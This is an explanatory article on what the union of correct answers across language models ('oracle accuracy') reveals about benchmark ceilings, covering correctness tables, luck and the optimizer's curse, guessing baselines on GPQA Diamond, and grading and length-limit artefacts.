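# What the union of correct answers across language models shows about benchmark ceilings

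## What a union of correct answers measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and to track progress between releases. Scores often climb quickly and then level off below 100%. Suppose the best models have scored about 80% on some test for a year. Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the remaining questions are too hard for the models or have wrong reference answers, in which case a perfect solver would also score about 80%.

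If two models each score 60% on a benchmark but solve different questions, the share of questions that at least one of them solves is higher than 60%. People often treat this combined share as what current models can do jointly, and assume that the questions no model solves are either too hard for the models or broken. Both interpretations can be right, but each depends on facts that aren't in the counts.

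### The correctness table

An item is one question, problem or task in a benchmark, and a pool is the set of models whose answers are combined. A grader marks each answer right or wrong. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with the answer key (the list of reference answers), a set of software tests, or another language model. The marks go in a correctness table, which has a row for each item and a column for each model. The table below is a small example with ten items and three models.

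| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 6 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 7 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 8 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 50% | 80% |

The best single model is the one with the highest accuracy over the whole benchmark. A and B tie at 60%, so we use A as the best single model. Union accuracy, which many papers call oracle accuracy, is the share of items that at least one model solved, here 80%. The all-wrong rate is the share that no model solved, or 100% minus union accuracy, here 20%. Complementarity is the degree to which the models solve different items. We measure it as union accuracy minus the best single model's accuracy, here 20 percentage points. If B and C had solved nothing outside items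 1 to 6, union accuracy would have been 60% and complementarity would have been zero.

Items 9 and 10 are never-solved items, which means only that none of these three models has answered them correctly so far. Suppose that item 9 has a typing error in its answer key, so a model that does the work correctly is marked wrong. Item 9 is then unsolvable, meaning that no solver could earn credit for it by legitimate work. Item 10 has a sound statement and a correct key but is hard, and a better model may solve it next year. The two rows look exactly alike, but half of the 20% all-wrong rate comes from the models' limits and half from a fault in the test, so the highest score anyone could honestly reach is 90%.

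### How much the other models add

There is a simple relation between these quantities. Write *a* for the accuracy of the best single model, *W* for the all-wrong rate and *U* for union accuracy. Since *U* = 1 − *W*,

*U* − *a* = (1 − *W*) − *a* = (1 − *a*) − *W*.

The union's gain over the best single model equals the share of items that model misses minus the share that every model misses. Model A misses items 7 to 10 (40%), and every model misses items 9 and 10 (20%). The other models therefore add only items 7 and 8, a gain of 20 percentage points.

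Chen (2026) states this identity in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures its terms on real models. In one test, 15 models answered 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0%, so it missed 15.0%. All 15 models missed the same six questions, or 3.0%. The union therefore scored 97.0%, a gain of 12.0 points over Sonnet alone. On an easier mix of 480 questions from several benchmarks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3% and the all-wrong rate was 3.3%, so the gain was 4.4 points.

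The two all-wrong rates are almost the same, and the gains differ by a factor of nearly three. A low all-wrong rate means that the ceiling is high. It does not tell anyone how far below the ceiling the best model already stands, and that distance is what a buyer of several models would want to know. The rates are also rough, since six questions out of 200 is a small count: the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. (For a pool of 67 models on competition mathematics, Chen puts the all-wrong rate at 5.2%.)

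For a pool of two models one can go a little further and say how large the gain could possibly be. It consists of the items that the weaker model solves and the stronger one misses. So it can exceed neither the weaker model's accuracy nor the stronger model's error rate. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) writes this limit in terms of the pair's average accuracy *m* and the gap Δ between the two accuracies:

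gain ≤ min(*m*, 1 − *m*) − Δ/2.

Models A and C average 55% and lie 10 points apart, so the gain can be at most 45 − 5 = 40 points. The actual gain is 10 points, from item 8 alone, because A also solves the other four items that C solves. At a fixed average accuracy, each additional point of difference between the models lowers the limit by half a point. The formula does not show whether the two models solve different items, so the table is needed for that.

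### What a vote or a router can reach

Several kinds of system answer a query by returning one answer from a pool of models. A router decides which model should answer, a vote returns the most common answer, and a cascade asks a cheap model first and turns to an expensive one when the cheap model's confidence is low. On item 10 every answer in the pool is wrong, so any such system gets it wrong. The same holds for every item counted in the all-wrong rate, *W*, so the system's accuracy can be at most 1 − *W*, the union accuracy. To reach that limit, the system would have to pick a correct answer every time the pool contains one. Chen proves the bound for any policy whose output is one of the models' own answers, including debates between models that end with one of the answers already given.

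A majority vote usually scores well below the bound. In the ten-item example, it gets items 1 to 5 right because at least two models answer each correctly. Only one model is right on each of items 6, 7 and 8. If the two wrong models give the same answer on each of these items, they outvote the correct one, and the vote scores 50%, below model A alone. If they give different answers, all three models tie, and breaking the ties at random gets one of the three items right on average, for a total of 60%. The union is 80% in both cases. Closing the gap would require knowing which model to trust on each item, and the votes don't contain that information.

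Systems outside this class can beat the union, for example by combining the models' probabilities instead of their finished answers. On a question with options P, Q and R, where Q is correct, one model might give P 40%, Q 35% and R 25%, and so answer P. Another might give P 25%, Q 35% and R 40%, and so answer R. Both are wrong, but averaging their probabilities gives Q 35% and the other two 32.5% each, so the combined answer is right. Such repairs are apparently rare, as *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* finds their contribution negligible in practice.

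Other systems write a new answer. In a "mixture of agents", for example, a model reads drafts from several others and composes its own. Suppose item 10 needs two steps, and model A gets only the first right while model B gets only the second right. Both drafts are marked wrong, but a model that reads them may combine the correct steps into a correct solution. The union bound doesn't rule this out, because the output is not one of the original answers. How often this happens has to be measured. Union accuracy is therefore a limit on choosing among the models' answers, not on everything the models can do together.

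The bound also doesn't apply to a system that asks the models again, because the table records answers from particular runs, and language models' answers usually vary between runs. A model that got an item wrong in the table may get it right on the fifth attempt without any change to the model. Researchers measure this effect with pass@N, the share of items solved at least once in N attempts, which is essentially the union of a single model's correct answers across its attempts.

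### The "oracle" in earlier research

The name "oracle accuracy" comes from work on classifier ensembles, which are groups of programs that each sort objects into classes. *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion* (Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin, 2001) compared 25 ways of merging classifiers. As a point of comparison, it included a hypothetical method called the "oracle", which assigns the correct class whenever at least one classifier has found it. Nobody can deploy the oracle, because that would require knowing the correct class in advance.

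Their results show the difficulty with using the oracle as a yardstick. The Satimage dataset consists of satellite pixels from six types of ground. With the largest training set, the best of six classifiers scored 80.6%, the best merging method 84.6% and the oracle 90.5%. The Phoneme dataset consists of speech sounds in two classes, nasal and oral. The best of ten classifiers scored 75.2%, the best merging method 78.0% and the oracle 97.6%. The gap between the best classifier and the oracle was more than twice as wide on Phoneme, yet merging gained less. Kuncheva and colleagues wrote that the gap "presumably" shows the potential of the pool, and suspected that dependencies between the classifiers kept the methods from using it. The number of classes also matters. With two possible labels, the oracle can easily score high because it fails only when all ten classifiers choose the same wrong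 label.

*A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) reports a more extreme case, with five very simple classifiers on a two-class problem. The best scores 53.5%, the others are near 50%, and the oracle reaches 99.5%. At least one of five independent coin tosses would match the correct label about 97% of the time (31 in 32), so the oracle score alone is little evidence of skill. The classifiers may still have real skill in different regions of the problem, which a good selector could exploit.

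*Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017), on identifying a writer's native language from a text in another language, warns of this inflation and adds a stricter measure called Accuracy@N. This measure ranks the labels by how many classifiers voted for them and counts an item as solved only if the correct label is among the top N. A correct label that only one of many classifiers chose, by luck, will seldom be in the top N.

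The stricter measure does not help everywhere. *Discriminating Similar Languages* (Goutte, Léger and colleagues, 2016) applied both measures to a contest in telling apart closely related languages, such as Croatian and Bosnian. The best of 22 entries scored 95.54%, a vote among all of them 96.04%, and the oracle 99.83%. Accuracy@2 was 99.47%, almost as high as the oracle, because the entries nearly always confused a language only with its one or two close relatives. Finding the correct label among the top two therefore proves little, since those two cover most of the plausible answers.

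### Why an item is never solved, or seems to be

The oracle in that contest missed 24 sentences, which no entry had classified correctly. Sixteen came from the group of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, and Goutte and colleagues gave twelve of these to six native speakers. The speakers were right 16.7% of the time on average, half the rate expected from guessing among three languages. On five of the twelve sentences, none of the speakers agreed with the official label. Some labels may be wrong, but the sentences may also contain cues that mislead both people and programs. Many such sentences would be expected, because the researchers had picked ones that every program misclassified. They could neither confirm nor rule out labelling errors.

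The evidence is clearer for a Portuguese sentence from the same study. The sentence names three Brazilian football clubs, and the vote among the entries misclassified it. Its words for "midfielder" and "season" show that it is European Portuguese. All eight Brazilian annotators recognised that it was not Brazilian Portuguese, though the two annotators from Portugal did not. The label is sound and the sentence contains the evidence needed to classify it, so the classifiers were at fault.

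There are more possible causes for language models, because they write free text, run into length limits and have read much of the internet. Some causes lead to a model being marked wrong when its answer was right or when it never had a fair chance, and others lead to it being marked right when it didn't deserve to be.

| What happened | Mark | What could change the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The item is too hard for every model in the pool | ✗ | A more capable model |
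| The models had too few attempts | ✗ | More attempts |
| The answer broke off at a length limit | ✗ | A higher limit |
| The grader misread a correct answer | ✗ | Regrading the stored answers |
| The answer key is wrong | ✗ | A corrected key |
| The statement is faulty or incomplete | ✗ | Repairing or removing the item |
| The model guessed | ✓ | Repeated attempts, or no answer options to choose from |
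| The tests let a faulty program through | ✓ | Stricter tests |
| The model had memorised the answer | ✓ | A new item of the same kind |

Several of these can change the counts even when the models' responses stay the same. Chen first used a grader that looked for the first answer letter in each response. This grader was unreliable on wordy models. Measured accuracy was off by 26 percentage points for one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, and by an average of 5 points across the pool. Chen then replaced the grader and regraded the stored responses. The best single model and the all-wrong rate are both calculated from the same table, so a grading error this large can distort either.

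A large recent example shows several causes at work in one benchmark. In *FINEXAM-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 10,198 multiple-choice questions like those in two professional finance qualifications and ran 17 models on them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.29%. All 17 missed the same 188 questions (1.84%), so the union of correct answers is 98.16%. The count alone doesn't show that all 188 are hard tests of financial reasoning.

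Of the 188 questions that every model got wrong, 141 lack something needed to answer them. Many questions in the original practice material share a case description, table or chart, and splitting the material into single questions separated some questions from this shared material. The other 47 of the 188 questions are complete, so the all-wrong rate among the benchmark's 7,625 complete questions is about 0.6%, a third of the original rate.

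The cause of the remaining failures is less certain. On 41 of the 188 questions, all 17 models chose the same wrong option. A wrong answer key, a tempting distractor or a misconception shared by the models would each produce that pattern. Finance-trained reviewers had checked every question twice, which makes wrong keys less likely but doesn't rule them out. Lin and colleagues think a preference for certain answer positions may also explain some of the failures. Option A is correct in 44.7% of the 188 questions, compared with 29.9% of the whole benchmark, but the models' answers to the 188 lean towards option B. Lin and colleagues also count cut-off and unreadable answers as wrong, so a cross in their table does not always mean that a model chose a wrong option.

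The incomplete questions also affect the count of solved questions, and by much more. The benchmark has 2,573 of them. If 141 were never solved, at least one model got credit for each of the other 2,432, or about 95%, even though those questions lacked information needed to answer them. The models may have picked up partial cues, remembered the material from training or guessed among three or four options.

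## Twenty-one models on sixteen benchmarks: how chance raises the union

Models can also get credit by luck on questions that are complete and correctly marked. A model's answers vary between runs, so when a table records one answer per model, a correct answer may come from a model that always solves the item or from one that solves it one time in ten. For many of the hard items, at least one model in a large pool is likely to succeed by luck, and each such success raises the union.

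To separate skill from luck, *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) collected ten answers from each of 21 models on every item of 16 benchmarks. Most of the models date from 2025, and they range from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to small open models. Most of the benchmarks test programming, and the others cover reasoning, medical calculation, factual questions, following instructions, and command-line tasks for agents.

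### Three quantities that look alike

Ten answers are enough to roughly estimate a model's success rate on an item. One can use these rates to calculate the one-choice ceiling. This is the accuracy of a chooser who knows each model's chance of success on each item but must pick one model before seeing its answer. The ceiling lies between the accuracy of the best single model and that of the union.

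Suppose model A solves an item 60% of the time and model B solves it 50% of the time. The chooser picks A and succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who sees both models' answers and can recognise a correct one fails only when both are wrong. If the two answers are independent, that happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases, so the union is 80%. The extra 20 points come from seeing the answers, so knowing more about A and B in advance would not lift the chooser above 60%.

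The table gives the results of Fowler and colleagues for four of the benchmarks and the average of all 16.

| Benchmark | Best single model | One-choice ceiling | Union, one answer per model | Union, ten answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming with many software libraries) | 35.8% | 49.1% | 66.7% | 77.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 40.8% | 49.0% | 57.4% | 74.2% |
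| MedCalcBench (medical calculations) | 70.5% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| HumanEval-X, Python (short programming problems) | 97.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 82.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 95.2% |

On average, perfect choice adds 6.4 points to the best single model's score. Seeing one answer from every model adds another 2.9, and nine further answers per model add 3.5. The extra answers add the most on Terminal-Bench, where they add 16.8 points, about twice what perfect choice adds there.

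The paper's subtitle is "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance". The 82% is an average reduction in errors. For each benchmark, Fowler and colleagues take the best single model's error rate and work out what fraction of it disappears in the union with ten answers per model. They then average the 16 fractions. On HumanEval-X in Python the error rate falls from 2.6% to zero, which counts as a 100% reduction. On BigCodeBench it falls from 64.2% to 22.5%, a far larger change in points, and counts as 65%. Five of the 16 benchmarks reach 100%, most of them from a best model that was already above 93%. If one averages the error rates first, they fall from 17.6% to 4.8%, which is a reduction of 73%. The same choice affects the figure for the one-choice ceiling, which is 54% by the paper's method and 36% if one averages the error rates first. (The best single model's average accuracy is also 82.4%,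 but that is a coincidence.)

The 82% also assumes that someone gathers 210 answers to every item and passes them to a judge that, as Fowler and colleagues state, makes no mistakes and costs nothing. Such a judge is imaginable for a programming task with a complete set of tests, but a judge that always knew the right result of a medical calculation would make the models unnecessary. The paper's cost table puts the ten-answer union at an average of $9.34 per item, against $0.17 for the best single model, yet its conclusion presents the 82% as a gain at matched cost. Fowler and colleagues point out that stopping at the first correct answer would reduce the cost, but they did not measure by how much.

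### Why the best of several noisy results is too high

The one-choice ceiling depends on success rates that nobody can observe directly. Taking the highest record any model has on each item and averaging over all items overestimates the ceiling, even when each individual record is a fair estimate.

If each of the 21 models solves an item exactly half the time, the one-choice ceiling on that item is 50%, whichever model the chooser picks. When each model answers the item ten times, most get four, five or six right, but a few get seven or eight by luck. The highest of the 21 scores is 7.9 out of ten on average, so a researcher who takes it as the ceiling will report about 79% for an item on which no model does better than 50%. Averaging over thousands of similar items doesn't remove the error, because it goes in the same direction each time.

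The mistake is to use the same answers to pick the best model and then to score it. Decision theorists call the effect the optimizer's curse. An older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions, where several bidders estimate the value of the same item and the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most.

Let *L* be the number of models, *G* the number of answers per model and σ the standard deviation of a single answer's score (0.5 for a model that is right half the time). A model's record over *G* answers has a standard deviation of σ/√*G*. The highest of *L* equally good records lies roughly √(2 ln *L*) standard deviations above the truth. Multiplying the two gives

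overstatement ≈ σ √(2 ln *L* / *G*).

Collecting four times as many answers per model halves the overstatement. In the example, using 40 answers instead of ten would lower the reported ceiling from 79% to about 65%, still well above 50%. The number of models matters less, since going from 21 to 42 raises the formula's value by only 11%. For small pools, the formula is a better guide to how the error shrinks than to its size. In the example it gives an error of 39 points, while the exact calculation gives 29.

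It also describes a bad case, in which all the models are equally good. If one model solves an item 95% of the time and the others 10%, the best model almost always has the highest observed success rate, and the overstatement is small. On items that every model always solves or always fails, σ is zero and so is the overstatement. The size of the overstatement on a real benchmark therefore depends on how many items have several models with middling success rates.

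### Two ways to correct it

Fowler and colleagues correct the ceiling in two ways. The first is extrapolation. They calculate the uncorrected ceiling for different numbers of answers per model, fit a curve to its fall as that number grows, and estimate its value with unlimited answers. The simple version of the curve is α + β*G*^(−λ), where α is the corrected ceiling. In their simulations, λ was 0.5 when the models' answers were independent, as in the formula above, and between 0.25 and 0.75 when they were correlated. But the simulated data followed this curve only from about 50 answers per model, and the real data have at most ten, so they use a more flexible curve with five adjustable parameters. They fit it to at most ten points, so the corrected ceiling depends a good deal on the shape of curve they chose.

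The second method estimates the success rates with a statistical model. It gives every item a difficulty and a topic, and every language model an aptitude for each topic. A small neural network turns these into a chance of success. If a language model got nine out of ten on one item but usually fails similar items, the method treats part of that score as luck and lowers the estimated rate. Unlike trusting every record, this also lowers the rate when the language model really is good at that item but not at similar ones. The corrected ceiling is the highest estimated rate for each item, averaged over all items. Fowler and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with known success rates and compared the results. Their published ceilings come from the extrapolation.

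The correction is small on most benchmarks. The average ceiling drops from 89.4% to 88.8%, and on six of the 16 benchmarks it doesn't change at the precision reported. BigCodeBench is the exception, where the ceiling drops from 53.6% to 49.1%. Before correction, choosing perfectly among the models seemed to add 17.8 points to the best single model's score. About a quarter of that gain was luck, which leaves 13.3 points.

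Collecting ten answers per model had already removed most of the luck, so luck matters more in an ordinary correctness table, which has only one answer per model. Every record is then either 0% or 100%, and the highest record is 100% whenever any model solved the item, so the uncorrected one-choice ceiling equals the union. On BigCodeBench that would be 66.7%. A researcher who used this union as the target for a system that picks one model per item would expect a gain of 31 points over the best single model. The corrected gain is less than half of that.

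### From success rates to a union

The relation between the two ceilings can be written out for a single item. If model *m* solves it with probability *p*ₘ, the one-choice ceiling is the largest of the *p*ₘ. If the models' answers are independent, the union is one minus the probability that all of them fail:

*U* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₗ).

If ten identical models each solve an item 10% of the time, the one-choice ceiling is 10%, since no pick is better than any other. The union is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. On a benchmark made of such items, ten answers from any one model would solve just as many items as one answer from each of the ten, so the gap between 10% and 65% comes from chance, even though it looks like strong complementarity.

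The 65% depends on independence, and the success rates alone don't guarantee it. At one extreme, the ten models could all succeed on the same occasions, and the union would be 10%. At the other, they could take turns, so that exactly one succeeds each time, and the union would be 100%. Any value in between is possible too. In general,

largest *p*ₘ ≤ *U* ≤ the sum of all *p*ₘ (or 100%, if the sum is larger).

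The formula assumes independence only in the sense that, on a given item, a lucky run by one model doesn't make a lucky run by another more or less likely. When each model draws its answer separately, there is no reason to expect such a link, so the product is the right formula. Models trained on similar data tend to find the same items hard, but the success rates already reflect that similarity.

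Stored answers from 11 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters show how far the union can exceed the one-choice ceiling. Each model answered every question 30 times. The benchmarks are GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). All figures are in percentage points.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
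| Excess, if answers are independent | 0.37 | 3.54 | 5.10 |
| Range the same success rates allow | 0 to 0.47 | 0 to 4.79 | 0 to 7.74 |
| Excess under different graders | 0.36 to 0.40 | 3.54 to 3.75 | 5.10 to 6.63 |
| Excess with one model family left out | 0.33 to 0.57 | 3.31 to 3.65 | 4.41 to 7.73 |

On MATH-500 the best single model scores 82.6%, the one-choice ceiling is 87.7% and the union is 91.3%. The union is 8.6 points above the best model, and a system that must pick a model before seeing an answer cannot gain about two fifths of those points. To check independence, one can compute the union from all the models' first stored answers, then from their second answers, and so on. The unions found this way are within 0.3 points of the product formula on all three benchmarks.

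The excess comes from a minority of items, those that no model solved every time and at least two models solved at least once. These make up 13 of the 500 GSM8K items, 113 of the 500 MATH-500 items and 73 of the 198 GPQA Diamond items. The average excess on these items is similar across the benchmarks, at 14 to 16 points. GPQA Diamond has the largest excess overall because a larger share of its items meet these conditions.

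The last two rows of the table use no new answers. Using different graders on the same GPQA Diamond responses changes the excess by a point and a half, and dropping a family of models can change it more. With only the three Qwen2.5 models in the pool, the excess is 0.55 points. Among all 2,047 possible pools of the 11 models, the largest excess on GPQA Diamond is 9.6 points, for a pool of six. A smaller pool can have a larger excess because adding a model may raise the one-choice ceiling by more than it raises the union. For example, two models at 50% have a ceiling of 50% and a union of 75%, but adding a third that always succeeds brings both to 100% and leaves no excess.

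The optimizer's curse also affects this measurement, but in the other direction. It inflates the estimated one-choice ceiling and leaves the product formula for the union correct on average, so the difference between them is too small. On MATH-500 the measured excess is zero with one answer per model, 2.4 points with five, 3.0 with ten and 3.5 with 30. It would probably grow a little with more answers.

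### Running everything a second time

A simple way to check for luck is to run the whole pool again and give credit only for success in both runs. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 ways of running one model, which it calls arms. One arm runs the model normally, and the other ten skip or repeat some of its layers. The test consisted of 980 questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

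They repeated the experiment on saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 from different points in its training. A quarter of the way through the first stage, the model scored 39.2% in normal operation, and the union of all 11 arms was 80.3%. Only 60.0% of the questions had an arm that succeeded in both runs, so about 20 points of the union were not repeatable. The finished model's union was nearly the same, 82.7%, but much less of it was due to chance, since 78.4% of the questions had an arm that succeeded in both runs. This is probably because the finished model varies its answers much less. Its median confidence in them was 99%, compared with 59% for the early version.

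Štefánik and colleagues call the repeated-success figure a conservative floor, because an arm that solves an item 70% of the time will often fail one of the two runs and lose credit. With many arms, however, one can still pass both runs by luck. If 11 independent arms each solve an item half the time, the chance that at least one succeeds twice is 96%, although the one-choice ceiling is 50%.

Choosing models on one set of answers and scoring them on another avoids this problem. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tried this in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, using models that one would expect to differ little. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, then collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 new problems. A version "covered" a problem if at least two of its 16 answers were correct,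 which met the paper's 10% threshold. Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than using the best single version throughout. When the versions were chosen on eight of the answers and scored on the other eight, the advantage shrank to 2.0 points.

They also estimated how large an advantage luck alone would produce. For each problem, they pooled the 80 marks from the five versions and randomly split them into five groups of 16. This keeps the problem's overall difficulty but removes any real difference between the versions. The shuffled data still showed an average advantage of 9.6 points, compared with the original 11.3. With 64 new answers per version instead of 16, the observed advantage fell to 5.8 points, and the shuffled data showed 4.7.

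The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the five versions are equally good on every problem. In simulations with a true advantage of about five points, the test detected it only half the time. Cakiroglu and colleagues also found real specialists when they trained two versions for longer and on different data, one on geometry and the other on a wider range of visual mathematics. Always choosing the right version for each problem would score 5.4 points higher than using the better version alone, and none of 2,000 reshuffles produced a gain that large.

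Models from different developers differ more than copies of one model do, so chance should account for less of their union. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on a large mixture of questions. With one answer per model, the union was 82.7%. With ten answers per model, and an item counted as solved only if at least one model got it right in most of its answers, the union fell by one point, to 81.7%. On nearly all the items that the pool solved, at least one model was right more often than not, which is much stronger evidence of complementarity than a union of single answers. This result fits the small corrections that Fowler and colleagues found on most of their benchmarks. It also suggests that luck probably accounts for the largest share of the union on BigCodeBench, which has low scores and many uncertain items.

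### What zero successes can exclude

Chance also affects the items at the other end of the table. An item that no model has solved may still have a success rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A run of *n* failures excludes, at 95% confidence, every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is

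*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* once *n* is more than about 30.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 132 | 2.2% |
| 330 | 0.9% |

A single failure on an item rules out almost no success rate. Even 132 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 2.2%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of solving the item at least once. Someone who can check answers easily, for instance with a program that verifies proofs, may well be able to solve such an item through repeated attempts.

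When the attempts come from several models, the bound applies to their average rate. On ten of the 500 MATH-500 items, each of the 11 open models failed all 30 attempts, for a total of 330 failures per item. Their average success rate on such an item is therefore probably below 0.9%. But each model made only 30 of those attempts, so one model's rate could be as high as 9.5% if the other ten never succeed. The bound also holds only under the conditions tested, including the prompt, length limit, grader and answer key.

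## GPQA Diamond: guessing on multiple-choice questions

A solver who knows nothing can still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. GPQA Diamond is a good place to see how much this matters, because three research groups have measured unions on it, with results between 88% and 100%. GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having web access and spending over half an hour per question on average. The Diamond subset consists of the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

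### Five unions and what blind guessers would score

If *K* solvers each pick one of four options at random, each misses with probability 0.75, and the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.75^*K*.

Ten guessers reach 94.4%, which would leave about 11 of the 198 questions unsolved. With 21 guessers the figure is 99.8%, and usually none or one would be left. The last column of the table applies the formula to the total number of answers each pool gave per question.

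| Pool | Questions | Answers per model | Best single model | Union | Union of blind guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 models, mostly from 2025 | 198 | 1 | 94.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| The same 21 models | 198 | 10 | 94.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 52 models | 130 | 1 | 84.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 11 open models | 198 | 1 | 50.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| The same 11 models | 198 | 30 | 50.4% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

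No pool beats the guessers by more than 0.2 points, and the 11 open models do worse than the guessers. So a union of 100% on this benchmark is not evidence that the models can answer every question.

The best of the 21 models scores 94.0% alone, which guessing can't explain. Fowler and colleagues put the one-choice ceiling at 99.0%, so for nearly every question some model in the pool is usually right. Only about one point of the union's 100% depends on seeing the answers before choosing.

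The result for 52 models comes from Josef Chen, whose all-wrong rates appeared in the first section. Each of 130 questions had a correct answer from at least one model, which puts the all-wrong rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. The result does not cover the other 68 questions, because each lacked an answer from at least one model.

### Why the 11 open models left questions unsolved

The 11-model figures come from *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026). These models are much weaker. They average 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and two score 13% and 15%. A model can score below 25% if the wrong options are plausible or if the grader can't find an answer in its response.

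More attempts also reduce the number of questions the pool leaves unsolved, from an average of about 24 with one answer per model to five with 30 answers per model. The difference is about 19 questions that these models solve only occasionally.

The choice of grader has a similar effect. Teng-Ruei Chen applied three grading programs to the same stored responses, and the union with one answer per model was 87.8%, 91.3% or 93.4%, so the all-wrong rate ranged from 6.6% to 12.2%. A human check gave limited help in choosing between the graders, because pairs of people who compared 30 GPQA responses with the reference answers reached a definite shared verdict on only 11. All 11 verdicts matched the grader that gave 87.8%.

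Limits on response length can distort scores even more. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested 12 models on the benchmark with a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per response. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of 198 questions right, or 41%, and 103 of its responses contained no readable answer. The testing company Vals AI measured 95.45% for a preview version of the same model. When the paper repeated the questions that had no readable answer with a limit of 8,192 tokens, 13 responses were still unreadable. If all the models in a pool were cut off this way, some questions would go unsolved because of the length limit rather than the difficulty of the science.

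### Models share wrong answers

The guessing formula assumes that solvers make mistakes independently, but the 11 open models tend to miss the same questions. If each model had its measured accuracy but its correct answers fell on random questions, independently of the other models, the union of their correct answers would cover 97.7% of the questions. The measured union is 87.8%, which leaves more than five times as many questions unsolved.

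Guessing is an even worse explanation for the five questions that the models missed in all 330 attempts. The probability of missing a given question 330 times in a row by blind guessing is about 1 in 10⁴¹. The models must have kept choosing wrong options or giving responses that the grader rejected.

The benchmark is designed to include tempting wrong options. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for suspicious answer keys by comparing how weaker and stronger models answer each item. On the GPQA questions it flags, weaker models choose almost at random, while stronger models converge on the same plausible wrong option. Adding strong models to a pool would do little to solve such a question, and a weak model guessing at random has a better chance of getting credit than another strong one.

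Shared mistakes reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it. Suppose each model has an 85% chance of choosing the same tempting wrong option and a 5% chance of choosing each of the other three, one of which is correct. If 21 models answer independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. The union would then include about two thirds of such questions, even though each model does far worse than the 25% expected from random guessing.

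### Two options instead of four

Guessing yields even more correct answers when there are only two options, as the near-random classifiers in the first section showed. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical in each of 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences that depend on features English lacks, then selected the ones that were hardest for current models. The best of 53 models scored 0.36 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and most scored near 0.

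Suppose the linguists, who chose the items to trick models, succeeded so well that each model had only a 10% chance of answering an item correctly. For any given item, the chance that at least one of 53 independent models would answer correctly would still be 99.6%. So it would not be surprising if every item had been answered correctly at least once.

Two programs are enough for a union of 100%. If one always answers "grammatical" and the other always answers "ungrammatical", one of them is right on every item. The models in M-GATE are biased towards "grammatical", as they accept faulty sentences more often than they reject sound ones. A pool of models that differ only in how readily they call a sentence ungrammatical would look highly complementary, even though none is better at judging grammar than the others.

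### Correcting for guessing

For a single model there is an old correction. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

*k* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75.

The best of the 11 open models, at 50.4%, would know 34% of the answers. The same reasoning applied to a union replaces 0.25 with the guessers' union, *G* = 1 − 0.75^*K*:

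*k* = (*U* − *G*) / (1 − *G*).

This estimate becomes unreliable for large pools. With 21 models, *G* is 99.76%. A union of 198 out of 198 gives *k* = 100%, but a union of 197 gives −112%. One question changes the estimate from perfect knowledge to an impossible value, so the baseline is useful mainly for showing that the union contains almost no information.

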